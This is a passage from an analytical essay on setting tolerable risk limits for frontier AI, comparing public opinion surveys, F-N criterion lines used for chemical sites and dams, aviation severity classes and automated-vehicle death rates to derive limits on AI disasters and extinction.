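Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The median estimates of the actual chance this century were 5% and 15%, so most respondents thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority. People who multiplied probabilities by deaths would probably have chosen a lower threshold, because even a 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

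These priorities were hard to shift. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, and most of them could then do the calculations correctly. The training did not change how highly they ranked preventing extinction compared with healthcare, education and other issues. In a separate experiment, participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they said preventing it should come first, from 20% to 9.5%, but again left their priorities unchanged.

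One of these surveys came close to comparing frontier AI with vehicles. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance. Healthcare came first, preventing extinction sixth and reducing car crashes last. We can't tell from the ranking why respondents put extinction ahead of crashes. They may have been thinking of the size of the disaster, the loss of the future or the state of existing road safety rules.

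### Polls about AI

Polls on AI itself find strong support for caution. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

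A person can support the ten-year delay without being catastrophe averse. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the delay would save 36 million lives on average. A planner who gave every death equal weight would accept the delay unless it did more harm than that, for example by holding up new medicines.

Another answer is harder to explain by counting deaths. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the average person had 40 years left to live, a 1% risk would shorten life expectancy by 0.4 years, far less than the 20 years gained. People who refuse may be averse to catastrophe, but they may also care about future generations or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Only 23% of the respondents trusted technology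 companies to ensure that AI is safe.

American voters also want developers to carry the burden of proof. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to agree. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so questions that force a choice are a better guide. When asked to choose, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems. On another question, 65% wanted compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% wanted voluntary review.

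People who want strict rules for AI may be thinking more about jobs and children's schoolwork than about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least.

### Should these preferences bind regulators?

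Regulators impose risks on the public and spend its money, so they need a good reason to overrule what it wants. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants in the studies they reviewed do not want catastrophe-averse policies for risks to life. Regulators who give large accidents extra weight because they think the public wants it are therefore mistaken about public opinion, at least for familiar hazards such as roads and railways.

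Regulators need not give each death in a large accident less weight just because survey respondents do. Someone who cannot feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000 has not concluded that the other 9,000 people matter less, and would probably be appalled at a policy that assumed so. An exponent of 0.84 that came from such numbing would therefore be a poor basis for regulation. But reluctance to condemn particular people is a moral reason that many people would stand by after reflection. The surveys seldom separate the two, so a regulator cannot tell how much of the measured preference to respect.

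It would be inconsistent to discount the road surveys because of numbing but accept dread of nuclear accidents as the public's considered judgement. Yeo warns against rejecting people's judgements merely because they conflict with a favoured theory, since that assumes the answer to the question being studied. Rejecting a judgement should require independent evidence that it is unreliable, such as a majority that reverses when the question mentions survivors instead of deaths.

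People can also misjudge how to achieve their goals. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a budget among several independent threats to humanity's survival. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly, leaving too little for the worst threats. The mistake matters much less when every threat is unlikely, as Elga acknowledges, but it is a reason to ask the public about goals and leave the allocation to analysts.

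The public has a stronger claim to decide how much risk is tolerable and who must show that a model meets the limit, because those are partly questions of value that people can answer without choosing an exponent. At least one developer seems not to have asked the public, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives its framework a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance.

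## How do regulators write limits that tighten with scale?

Regulators of chemical plants, dams and aircraft already require larger accidents to be rarer. Britain and the Australian state of New South Wales tighten their limits in proportion to the number of deaths, which involves no catastrophe aversion. The Netherlands tightens its limit for hazardous sites more than proportionally, but officials may approve a site that exceeds it.

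### From a list of accidents to a criterion line

An F-N curve shows how often an activity causes accidents with N or more deaths, for each N. To draw one for a chemical site, an analyst lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. The analyst then adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident and working down. Both axes are usually logarithmic, because frequencies and death tolls can range over many powers of ten.

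The regulator compares this curve with a criterion line, above which the risk is intolerable. The usual formula is

F = C/N^a,

where C is the tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and a is the slope. If a is 1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. Any slope above 1 makes the line a scale-weighted criterion, meaning that the tolerated frequency falls faster than the number of deaths rises.

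Suppose a site could have a fire that kills 10 people, an explosion that kills 40 or a toxic cloud that kills 200. The table compares the site's F-N curve with two lines that meet at 10 deaths. All frequencies are per million years.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents with exactly N deaths | Accidents with N or more deaths | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
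| 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The site meets the slope-1 limit at every point, but at 200 deaths it exceeds the slope-2 limit by a factor of four. The company could meet the stricter limit by making the toxic cloud four times rarer, or by storing less gas so that a release would kill at most 100 people. The second option works because a slope-2 limit allows four times the frequency when the death toll is halved.

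For a site with only one possible accident, the slope plays the same role as the aversion exponent. A slope of 2 therefore matches an exponent of 2, far above the 0.84 that Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road accidents.

### The Dutch line

The slope-2 limits in the table come from the Netherlands. *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a policy rule of the province of South Holland, gives three points on the line. Accidents with 10 or more deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more at most once in ten million years, and those with 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. For routes that carry dangerous goods, the tolerated frequencies are ten times higher and apply to each kilometre.

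The line has always guided officials' decisions without binding them. In 1993 the responsible minister defined it as a value to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable, with the aim of preventing social disruption. If a site exceeds it, South Holland requires a second calculation that leaves out workers at neighbouring hazardous sites, and if necessary a third that includes extra safety measures. If the result is still too high, the province decides whether to accept the risk anyway.

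National law stopped prescribing these calculations when a new planning act took effect in January 2024. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, the act replaces the old test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, where an accident could kill people even indoors. Authorities must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) reports that an evaluation had found that F-N curves did not fit the way officials and citizens think about risk. South Holland kept the calculation because it is densely populated and heavily industrial.

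### The British point

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a single point instead of a line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident with 50 or more deaths is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that political judgement about one place rather than on a theory of how bad large accidents are.

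HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for its inspectors, later extended the point to other death tolls by drawing a line of slope 1 through it, which gives F = 0.01/N. It noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. It also stated that HSE did not enforce risk reductions justified only by societal risk. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing the underlying framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

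At 1,000 deaths, the accident frequency on the British line is 10,000 times that on the Dutch line. Part of the gap exists because the British line marks what is intolerable, while the Dutch line marks what officials must justify. In *Risk Criteria*, the engineering consultant Lewis (2007) found that regulators' upper limits differed by a factor of more than 100, and questioned the merits of the Dutch one because it was so restrictive.

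### Dams in New South Wales

F-N charts are also the most common criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*. They have legal force in New South Wales, where the *Dams Safety Regulation 2019* requires owners to calculate a "societal risk rating" at least once every five years. If the rating is above 0.001 for an existing dam, or 0.0001 for a proposed one, the owner must send the report to the regulator, which can order specific steps to reduce the risk by a deadline.

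The regulation defines the rating as the yearly probability of failure multiplied by the number of deaths. For dams that can fail in several ways, Dams Safety NSW's *Societal and individual risk rating methodology* (2019), since replaced by a 2022 version, uses the highest value of F × N on the F-N curve rather than expected deaths. Keeping that value below 0.001 is the same as keeping the whole curve below the line F = 0.001/N.

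WaterNSW's *Annual Dams Safety Standards Reports 2025* (2025) includes a dam rating of 0.00000169, about 600 times lower than the limit for an existing dam. A review of the underlying act reported in November 2025, and the state is now considering changes to the regulation (the timetable is in NSW DCCEEW's *Dams Safety NSW*).

| Rule | Slope | Tolerated frequency of 100 or more deaths | Effect of exceeding it |
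|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch line, hazardous sites | 2 | Once in 10 million years | Officials must justify approval where they still use the line |
| British point, extended | 1 | Once in 10,000 years | Intolerable in principle, though HSE did not enforce purely societal limits |
| New South Wales, existing dams | 1 | Once in 100,000 years | Regulator can order improvements |
| New South Wales, proposed dams | 1 | Once in a million years | Regulator can order improvements |

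Officials have more freedom to set aside the table's only scale-weighted criterion than any of the others. Current practice therefore weakly supports the argument's second premise, that large simultaneous losses deserve more than proportional weight.

### Dividing a national limit among sites

A limit for one site does not determine the national risk, which also depends on how many sites there are. TU Delft shows how to start from a national cap and work down. The cap is

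E + kσ ≤ 100β,

where E is the expected number of deaths a year, σ is the standard deviation, k sets how much the planner dislikes uncertainty in the total, and β is lower for risks that people do not choose.

Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation is then about N√(Mp), which is much larger than the expected deaths if accidents are rare and large. Ignoring the expected deaths, the cap becomes

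p ≤ [100β/(k√M)]²/N².

The slope is 2 because the standard deviation rises in proportion to N but only with the square root of p. If N doubles, p has to fall by a factor of four to keep the standard deviation the same. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, the squared bracket is 0.001, which reproduces the Dutch line.

This works only if the sites fail independently. If one fault would make all 1,000 fail together, the standard deviation would be about 1,000N√p, and the tolerated probability for each site would have to be 1,000 times lower. If a regulator divided a national limit among vehicle fleets or AI models that share a weakness, but treated them as independent, the individual limits would be much too high.

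Companies can divide a limit in the same way. Lewis imagines a company that would struggle to survive if accidents with 10 or more deaths happened more than once in 10 years, or if those with 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. A line through the two points has a slope of about 1.5. If the company shares the limit equally among 30 facilities, each may have an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once in 300 years. The slope is steep because it accounts for the further harm that a disaster does to the company.

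### Severity classes

Aviation regulators tighten limits in steps rather than continuously. They classify each possible failure of an aircraft's systems by its effects. A major failure, which might injure people, may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, may happen at most once in ten million hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour).

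The limits tighten a hundredfold from one class to the next but do not tighten within the top class. A failure that would destroy an airliner with 50 people on board has the same limit as one that would destroy an airliner with 500. This matters little in aviation, because the size of an aircraft caps how many people can die, but it would matter a great deal for frontier models. California's SB 53 has a single class of catastrophe that starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a probability limit for that class would be the same for 51 deaths as for 51 million.

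The aviation limit also applies to each type of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, each just within the limit, could have a catastrophic failure every ten million hours. A regulator of frontier AI who copied this rule would have to decide what counts as a separate failure, and a developer could make a model look safer by splitting one danger into many.

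### Evans and Verlander's objections

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) sets out the reasoning. A system's score is the largest ratio of the F-N curve's height to the criterion line's height at any N. A score of 1 is just tolerable, and anything higher is intolerable. The chemical site in the first table scores 0.46 against the slope-1 line and 4 against the slope-2 line.

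Their first objection is that this score depends only on the worst point of the curve. With the line F = 0.001/N, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people once in a million years scores 1 and has 0.001 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve follows the line from one death to 1,000, also scores 1, but its smaller accidents bring the total to about 0.0075 expected deaths a year, more than seven times as many. A regulator who used only the line would consider the two plants equally tolerable.

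Evans and Verlander regard the inconsistency as more serious. If two systems are each just tolerable, their combination should be just tolerable too, as long as the regulator also combines their allowances. Suppose the line is F = 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Both are exactly on the line, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1.

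Together, the two systems have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 0.01 with 100 or more. Their combined allowance is 2/N, which is 0.2 at 10 deaths and 0.02 at 100. The combined curve reaches 55% of the allowance at 10 deaths and 50% at 100, so the score is 0.55. The pair seems to be well within its allowance, although neither system is by itself.

Assessing two systems together could change a regulator's decision. If both systems had 80% more accidents, each would score 1.8 and fail. Judged together against the doubled line, they would score 0.99 and pass, even though the danger would be the same. An AI developer with several models could exploit such a rule by asking for a joint assessment.

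Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility, or average harm, instead. A regulator chooses a disutility u(N) for an accident with N deaths, multiplies it by the frequency of such accidents, and sums the results over all death tolls. A cap on this total avoids the inconsistency because combining systems adds together both their harms and their allowances. If u(N) = N, each of the two systems causes one expected death a year, so together they cause two, which equals their combined allowance.

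The cap can also be catastrophe-averse, so someone who wants stricter treatment of large disasters doesn't need a criterion line. With u(N) = N^1.2, the expected disutility is about 1.6 for the first system, 2.5 for the second and 4.1 for the pair. The regulator still has to justify the exponent, but grouping the systems differently no longer changes the answer.

### When the frequencies are uncertain

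The frequencies in an F-N curve for a rare disaster may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, considers how to rank F-N curves despite this uncertainty. Researchers had summarised the curves by disutility since the mid-1970s, but Bedford shows that their formula, though it gives extra weight to disasters, does not account for uncertainty in the accident frequencies.

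Suppose one plant is known to have a disaster once in 1,000 years on average. A second plant's true rate is equally likely to be once or 19 times in 10,000 years. The average rate is the same, so the standard formula gives both plants the same expected disutility. Bedford proposes a family of formulas with two adjustable numbers, one for aversion to disasters and one for aversion to risk, which can rank the second plant as worse.

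Squaring each possible rate before averaging gives the uncertain plant a score 81% higher than the known one. This calculation illustrates the effect but is not Bedford's formula. A regulator could use such a rule to be stricter with frontier models than with vehicles, even if the best estimates of expected deaths were equal, because the estimates for frontier models are less certain. The extra strictness would shrink as evidence accumulated, whereas a penalty for large death tolls would remain.

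### The case for keeping the lines

HSE defended its criterion by saying that "in the absence of much else it has proved a helpful tool". An F-N curve contains information that a single total leaves out, such as whether the danger comes from frequent small fires or one rare explosion. South Holland adds that the calculation shows which accident contributes most to the risk and how much a proposed safety measure would help.

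Expected deaths also have practical drawbacks as a measure of risk. Lewis points out that the measure tends to favour whichever design needs the fewest workers, and knew of no organisation that set an explicit limit on it. Since 2022, the EU has had something close to such a limit in its example figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for automated vehicles.

Evans and Verlander's objections are also weaker when exceeding a line only triggers closer examination. In New South Wales, a dam above the threshold goes to the regulator, who then decides what the owner must do. In South Holland, exceeding the line leads to further calculations. A trigger that depends on the worst point may miss some dangerous sites, but it doesn't have to be the final judgment on the sites it catches.

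### What would carry over to frontier models

The owner of a dam can map the area that would flood and count the people in it, and that count is the most who could die. No such map exists for a pathogen made with an AI model's help. Planners cannot protect people from a pandemic by keeping houses away from its source, as they can with a chemical plant. The Dutch attention areas therefore have no obvious counterpart for frontier AI.

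A criterion line can apply to activities without a fixed location. The Dutch apply theirs to each kilometre of a transport route, and aviation regulators count flight hours. But the regulator must define what the limit covers. HSE counts everything that one company controls at a chemical site as a single activity. A frontier AI regulator would have to choose whether the limit covers one version of a model, all of a developer's models, or all frontier models together. Because of the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found, this choice could determine whether a developer meets the limit.

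The lack of an accident record is a more serious difficulty, although regulators don't always rely on past accidents. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* draws its curves from British accidents between 1967 and 2001, but nobody could observe the once-in-a-billion-year accident on the Dutch line. Analysts calculate the frequency of such accidents, often with an event tree, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster. New South Wales accepts this method for dams.

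An event tree for a pandemic caused with a model's help might include the probabilities that someone attempts an attack, that the model provides decisive help despite its safeguards, and that the disease spreads. AI developers can test the safeguards, but they have little data on the other steps, whereas dam engineers have flood records and long experience of how dams fail. Attackers can also change their methods in response to the safeguards. The resulting F-N curve would therefore be a wide band. If the band crossed the criterion line, the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.

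Regulators usually count only deaths in their own territory, so national limits that each look strict can together be far too lax for a worldwide disaster. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, spread evenly over 100 countries. If each country counted only its own 10,000 deaths, a line with a slope of 1 would allow the disaster 100 times as often as a worldwide line with the same slope and the same C. With a slope of 2, the national line would allow it 10,000 times as often.

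HSE also warned that its criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as burst dams or crowds in sports stadiums. A worldwide disaster differs from a chemical accident much more than those do. The choice of slope also matters more at larger scales. Between 1,000 deaths and a billion, a slope-1 limit becomes a million times stricter and a slope-2 limit a trillion times stricter. No regulator chose its slope with such numbers in mind, so the existing limits are weak evidence of what society would tolerate from frontier AI.

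The stricter treatment of new projects is easier to apply to AI. New South Wales sets a limit ten times lower for proposed dams than for existing ones. HSE explains in its planning advice that refusing permission for new houses near a chemical plant costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can be expensive. An unreleased model is like a proposed dam because delaying it is usually easier than withdrawing it once businesses depend on it. The case for stricter limits before release is even stronger for models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot withdraw once they are released.

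## What limit for frontier models follows from the limit for vehicles?

If automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States and killed people at the rate in the EU's example figure, about 10,000 people would die each year. If the country allowed the same number of expected deaths from frontier models, it could accept at most a one-in-800,000 chance of human extinction each year, which is far below the risk that many AI experts fear. The same limit would allow ten AI disasters a year that each killed 1,000 people, which hardly anyone would want. Catastrophe aversion makes the limits on both extinction and smaller disasters stricter, but so does basing them on one company's fleet instead of the whole country's driving.

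### From hours of driving to a single disaster

EU law gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour only as an example. The figure refers to hours of vehicle operation, as Ciuffo and colleagues specify, so an hour's journey counts the same in a full coach as in a car with one occupant. The yearly total of deaths under this limit therefore depends on how many hours American vehicles spend on the road. The 2024 toll of 39,254 deaths, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles, implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Assuming an average speed of 33 miles an hour, those miles took about 10¹¹ hours.

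Multiplying 10¹¹ hours by 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour gives 10,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the 2024 toll. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour would raise the total to about 13,000, and assuming 40 would lower it to about 8,000. Neither change matters much, because the limits for frontier models range over many powers of ten.

Most fatal crashes kill one person, so it is reasonable to treat the total as 10,000 accidents with one death each. Such an accident has a weight of 1 whatever the aversion exponent g, which makes the total weight 10,000 as well. A disaster with N deaths has a weight of N^g. If the country allows frontier models the same total weight, and they can cause only one kind of disaster, the tolerated number of disasters a year is

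F = 10,000/N^g.

With an exponent of 1.2, for example, 1,000 deaths have a weight of 1,000^1.2 = 3,981, and 10,000/3,981 is about 2.5 disasters a year. The table shows the same calculation for three other exponents and for the death of all eight billion people. The exponent of 0.84 is Rheinberger's estimate from choices about road accidents, and the exponent of 2 matches the slope of the Dutch line for hazardous sites.

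| Exponent g | Weight of 1,000 deaths | Tolerated disasters a year | Weight of 8 billion deaths | Tolerated yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 331 | 30 | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

If frontier models could cause several kinds of disaster, the combined weight of those disasters would have to stay below 10,000, as under the cap Evans and Verlander propose.

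### Extinction

Even the catastrophe-accepting exponent of 0.84 sets a strict limit on the yearly chance of extinction, about one in 21,000. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) counts Evan Hubinger's estimate among the recent wave of warnings. His estimate comes to about 1% a year, which is 200 times the limit at 0.84 and 8,000 times the neutral limit. The exponent would have to fall to about 0.6 before a 1% yearly chance became tolerable. At that exponent, 1,000 deaths in one disaster would count for no more than about 65 separate deaths.

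Less alarming estimates also exceed the limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an average forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, AI's share is about 0.04% a year, which is eight times the limit at 0.84 and more than 300 times the neutral one. The paper also lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as 0%. Someone who shares that estimate could accept every limit in the table and see no reason to slow down.

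A critic of strict extinction limits therefore gains little by rejecting catastrophe aversion. The critic would still have to argue that the probability of extinction is tiny, or that the benefits of AI justify far more than 10,000 deaths a year.

A limit on individual risk gives a similar result without an exponent. Because extinction kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals its yearly probability. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit individual risk to one in a million a year. Applied to extinction, this limit allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁶, close to the neutral limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶.

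The neutral limit compares deaths worldwide with driving deaths in one country. An American regulator who counted only the country's 340 million people would get a limit of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, 24 times looser than the neutral limit. Under that limit, each American would be as likely to die in an AI extinction as in a crash involving an automated vehicle.

### Disasters that kill thousands

Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Such a disaster might kill dozens or thousands. If each disaster killed 1,000 people, an exponent of 0.84 would allow about 30 disasters a year, or 30,000 deaths, three times the total for vehicles. An exponent of 2 would allow one disaster a century, or ten deaths a year on average. If each disaster killed 50 people, roughly where California's definition of a catastrophe begins, the limit would be about 370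 disasters a year with the lower exponent and four with the higher.

For smaller disasters, the choice of exponent determines whether frontier models would be allowed to cause more deaths than vehicles or far fewer. The exponent changes the extinction limit by a much larger factor, but for every exponent in the table, that limit is below the risk estimated by people who take the danger seriously.

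The near-universal horror at ten such disasters a year has a simpler explanation than catastrophe aversion. If automated vehicles killed 10,000 Americans a year, they would replace human drivers who kill 39,000, so 29,000 fewer people would die. Deaths from AI disasters would add to existing ones, unless the same models prevented deaths elsewhere, for example by speeding up medical research. Someone who gives every death equal weight can therefore welcome the vehicles and still object to the disasters.

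Industrial limits are also far stricter than ten disasters a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ a year, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ a year, the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Even the British limit is ten million times stricter than the neutral figure derived from vehicles. Much of this gap arises because an industrial limit often covers a single site or route, while the 10,000 deaths cover a whole country's driving.

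### Starting from one fleet

The comparison could instead start with a single operator whose vehicles drive 10⁷ hours a year, about as much as 2,300 cars working 12 hours a day. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow this fleet one death a year. The formula would then become F = 1/N^g, and every limit would be 10,000 times stricter than before.

| Exponent g | Disaster with 1,000 deaths | Yearly chance of extinction |
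|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Once in 330 years | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.2 | Once in 4,000 years | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | Once in a million years | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

For a disaster with 1,000 deaths, the choice of starting total affects the limit more than the choice of exponent. Raising the exponent from 0.84 to 2 makes the limit about 3,000 times stricter, but two regulators who agree on how bad large disasters are could still set limits that differ by a factor of 10,000 if one starts from the fleet and the other from the whole country. A neutral planner who starts from the fleet gets the same limit as a planner who starts from the whole country with an exponent of 2.33.

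A different starting figure gives a different limit. A former ExxonMobil engineer writes in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* that oil companies routinely accept, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one hazard. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for arguing against building superintelligent AI.) Starting from that figure, a neutral planner would limit the yearly chance of extinction to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴.

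The national total is a better starting point than one operator's total for comparing the two technologies as a whole. An operator's total grows with its fleet, so an operator that bought ten times as many cars could cause ten deaths a year instead of one. It is hard to see why that should entitle an AI developer to run ten times the risk of extinction. Even the national total is a generous starting point, because using it assumes that frontier AI is already as useful to the country as all of its road transport.

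A regulator could also apply the hourly rate directly to AI use. If 800 million people each used ChatGPT for an hour a week, that would be about 4 × 10¹⁰ hours a year, and the rate would allow about 4,000 deaths, not far from the total for American driving. But hours are a poor measure of exposure to a frontier model, since one user planning an attack may add more risk than millions who want help with an email.

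### How far can the exponent stretch?

The exponent of 0.84 comes from a study of accidents with at most six deaths. Extending it to extinction implies that each of eight billion deaths counts 2.6% as much as a death in an ordinary crash. Nobody in the study endorsed this, and many would surely reject it.

The effect of a small error in the exponent also grows with the size of the disaster. If the true exponent were 0.94 instead of 0.84, the weight of an accident with six deaths would rise by about 20%, which a survey could easily miss, but the weight of eight billion deaths would rise almost tenfold.

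The exponent also doesn't have to be the same at every scale. People may see little difference between four deaths and six but a large one between losing a village and losing a country, so a planner could reasonably use 0.84 for bus crashes and a higher exponent for losses in the millions. The Dutch exponent of 2 is no better justified than 0.84 for losses that large. The extinction limits are best read as a range, from about one in 21,000 a year to what is effectively a ban.

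### Dividing the limit among developers

If a government adopted the neutral extinction limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ a year for all frontier models together, ten developers with equal shares would get 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ each. A developer with four models in use could allow each model about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and would then have to divide that among the ways the model might cause extinction, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control.

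Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators handled a similar problem with rocket launches. The regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but companies can now offset more of one danger with less of another.

For extinction, dividing the limit this way is safe even if the models share weaknesses, because the chance that at least one model causes extinction cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Shared weaknesses matter more for smaller disasters, because several could happen at once. With an exponent of 1.2, ten separate disasters that each kill 1,000 people have a total weight of about 39,800, while a single disaster that kills 10,000 has a weight of about 63,100.

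The shares also depend on what counts as a developer's own contribution. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that a model causes, but they note it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each developer can treat the risk from those models as already present. If 20 successive releases each add 10⁻⁷ to the yearly chance of extinction, every release is within a developer's share of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, but together they add 2 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit for the whole industry.

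In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not be allowed to justify releasing a model with downloadable weights by comparing it only with models already available, which they call a slippery slope. A fixed limit on the industry's total risk would prevent this problem, but each new developer would reduce the others' shares, and existing developers would probably object.

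### Proposals without a number

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to set a limit for frontier AI, but do not say what it should be: observing which risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Deriving a limit from vehicles is an example of copying another industry. They suspect that AI may need a full cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

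Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation provides, measured by airline revenue, for each death it causes, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this method would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific breakthrough.

Raman and colleagues also leave the numbers to others, offering templates with percentages for policymakers to fill in. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would set the threshold at a model that is "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning an attack. This is a capability threshold, so it cannot be compared directly with a limit such as 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. They want a margin of safety that keeps the threshold well short of the point where severe harm becomes likely. They also hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler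 and colleagues would let greater benefits loosen the limit.

### Russell's figures

Stuart Russell only recently proposed a numerical limit. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he still considered "safe" too ill-defined to be a requirement. He instead asked developers to prove that their systems would not do certain things, such as copy themselves or break into other computers.

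By December 2025 Russell had settled on an acceptable extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes pre-trial testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which Russell argued that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell, at a conference in Munich, compared the same figure with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. The interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* puts the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in ten million.

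The meltdown figure changed by a factor of ten while the limit on extinction stayed at one in 100 million, which suggests that the limit rests mainly on the asteroid comparison. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must keep the risk of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 10⁻⁶. If Russell had started from the limit for core damage and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, as in the interview, the limit on extinction would have been between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁸.

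The risk from asteroids is an attractive standard because an AI industry that met it would add little to a danger humanity already faces. But people get nothing in return for bearing that risk, so we can learn little from it about how much risk they would accept for the benefits of AI.

Russell's limit, a one in 100 million chance per year of killing all eight billion people alive, equals 80 expected deaths a year. It is 125 times stricter than the neutral limit from American driving and close to the limit with an exponent of 1.2, although Russell does not appeal to catastrophe aversion.

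Koch also reports Russell's claim that humanity is "off by a factor of 10m", because some chief executives put the risk of extinction near one in ten. That factor comes from comparing a risk with no stated period to a yearly limit, so it is ten times too large if the one in ten covers a decade.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

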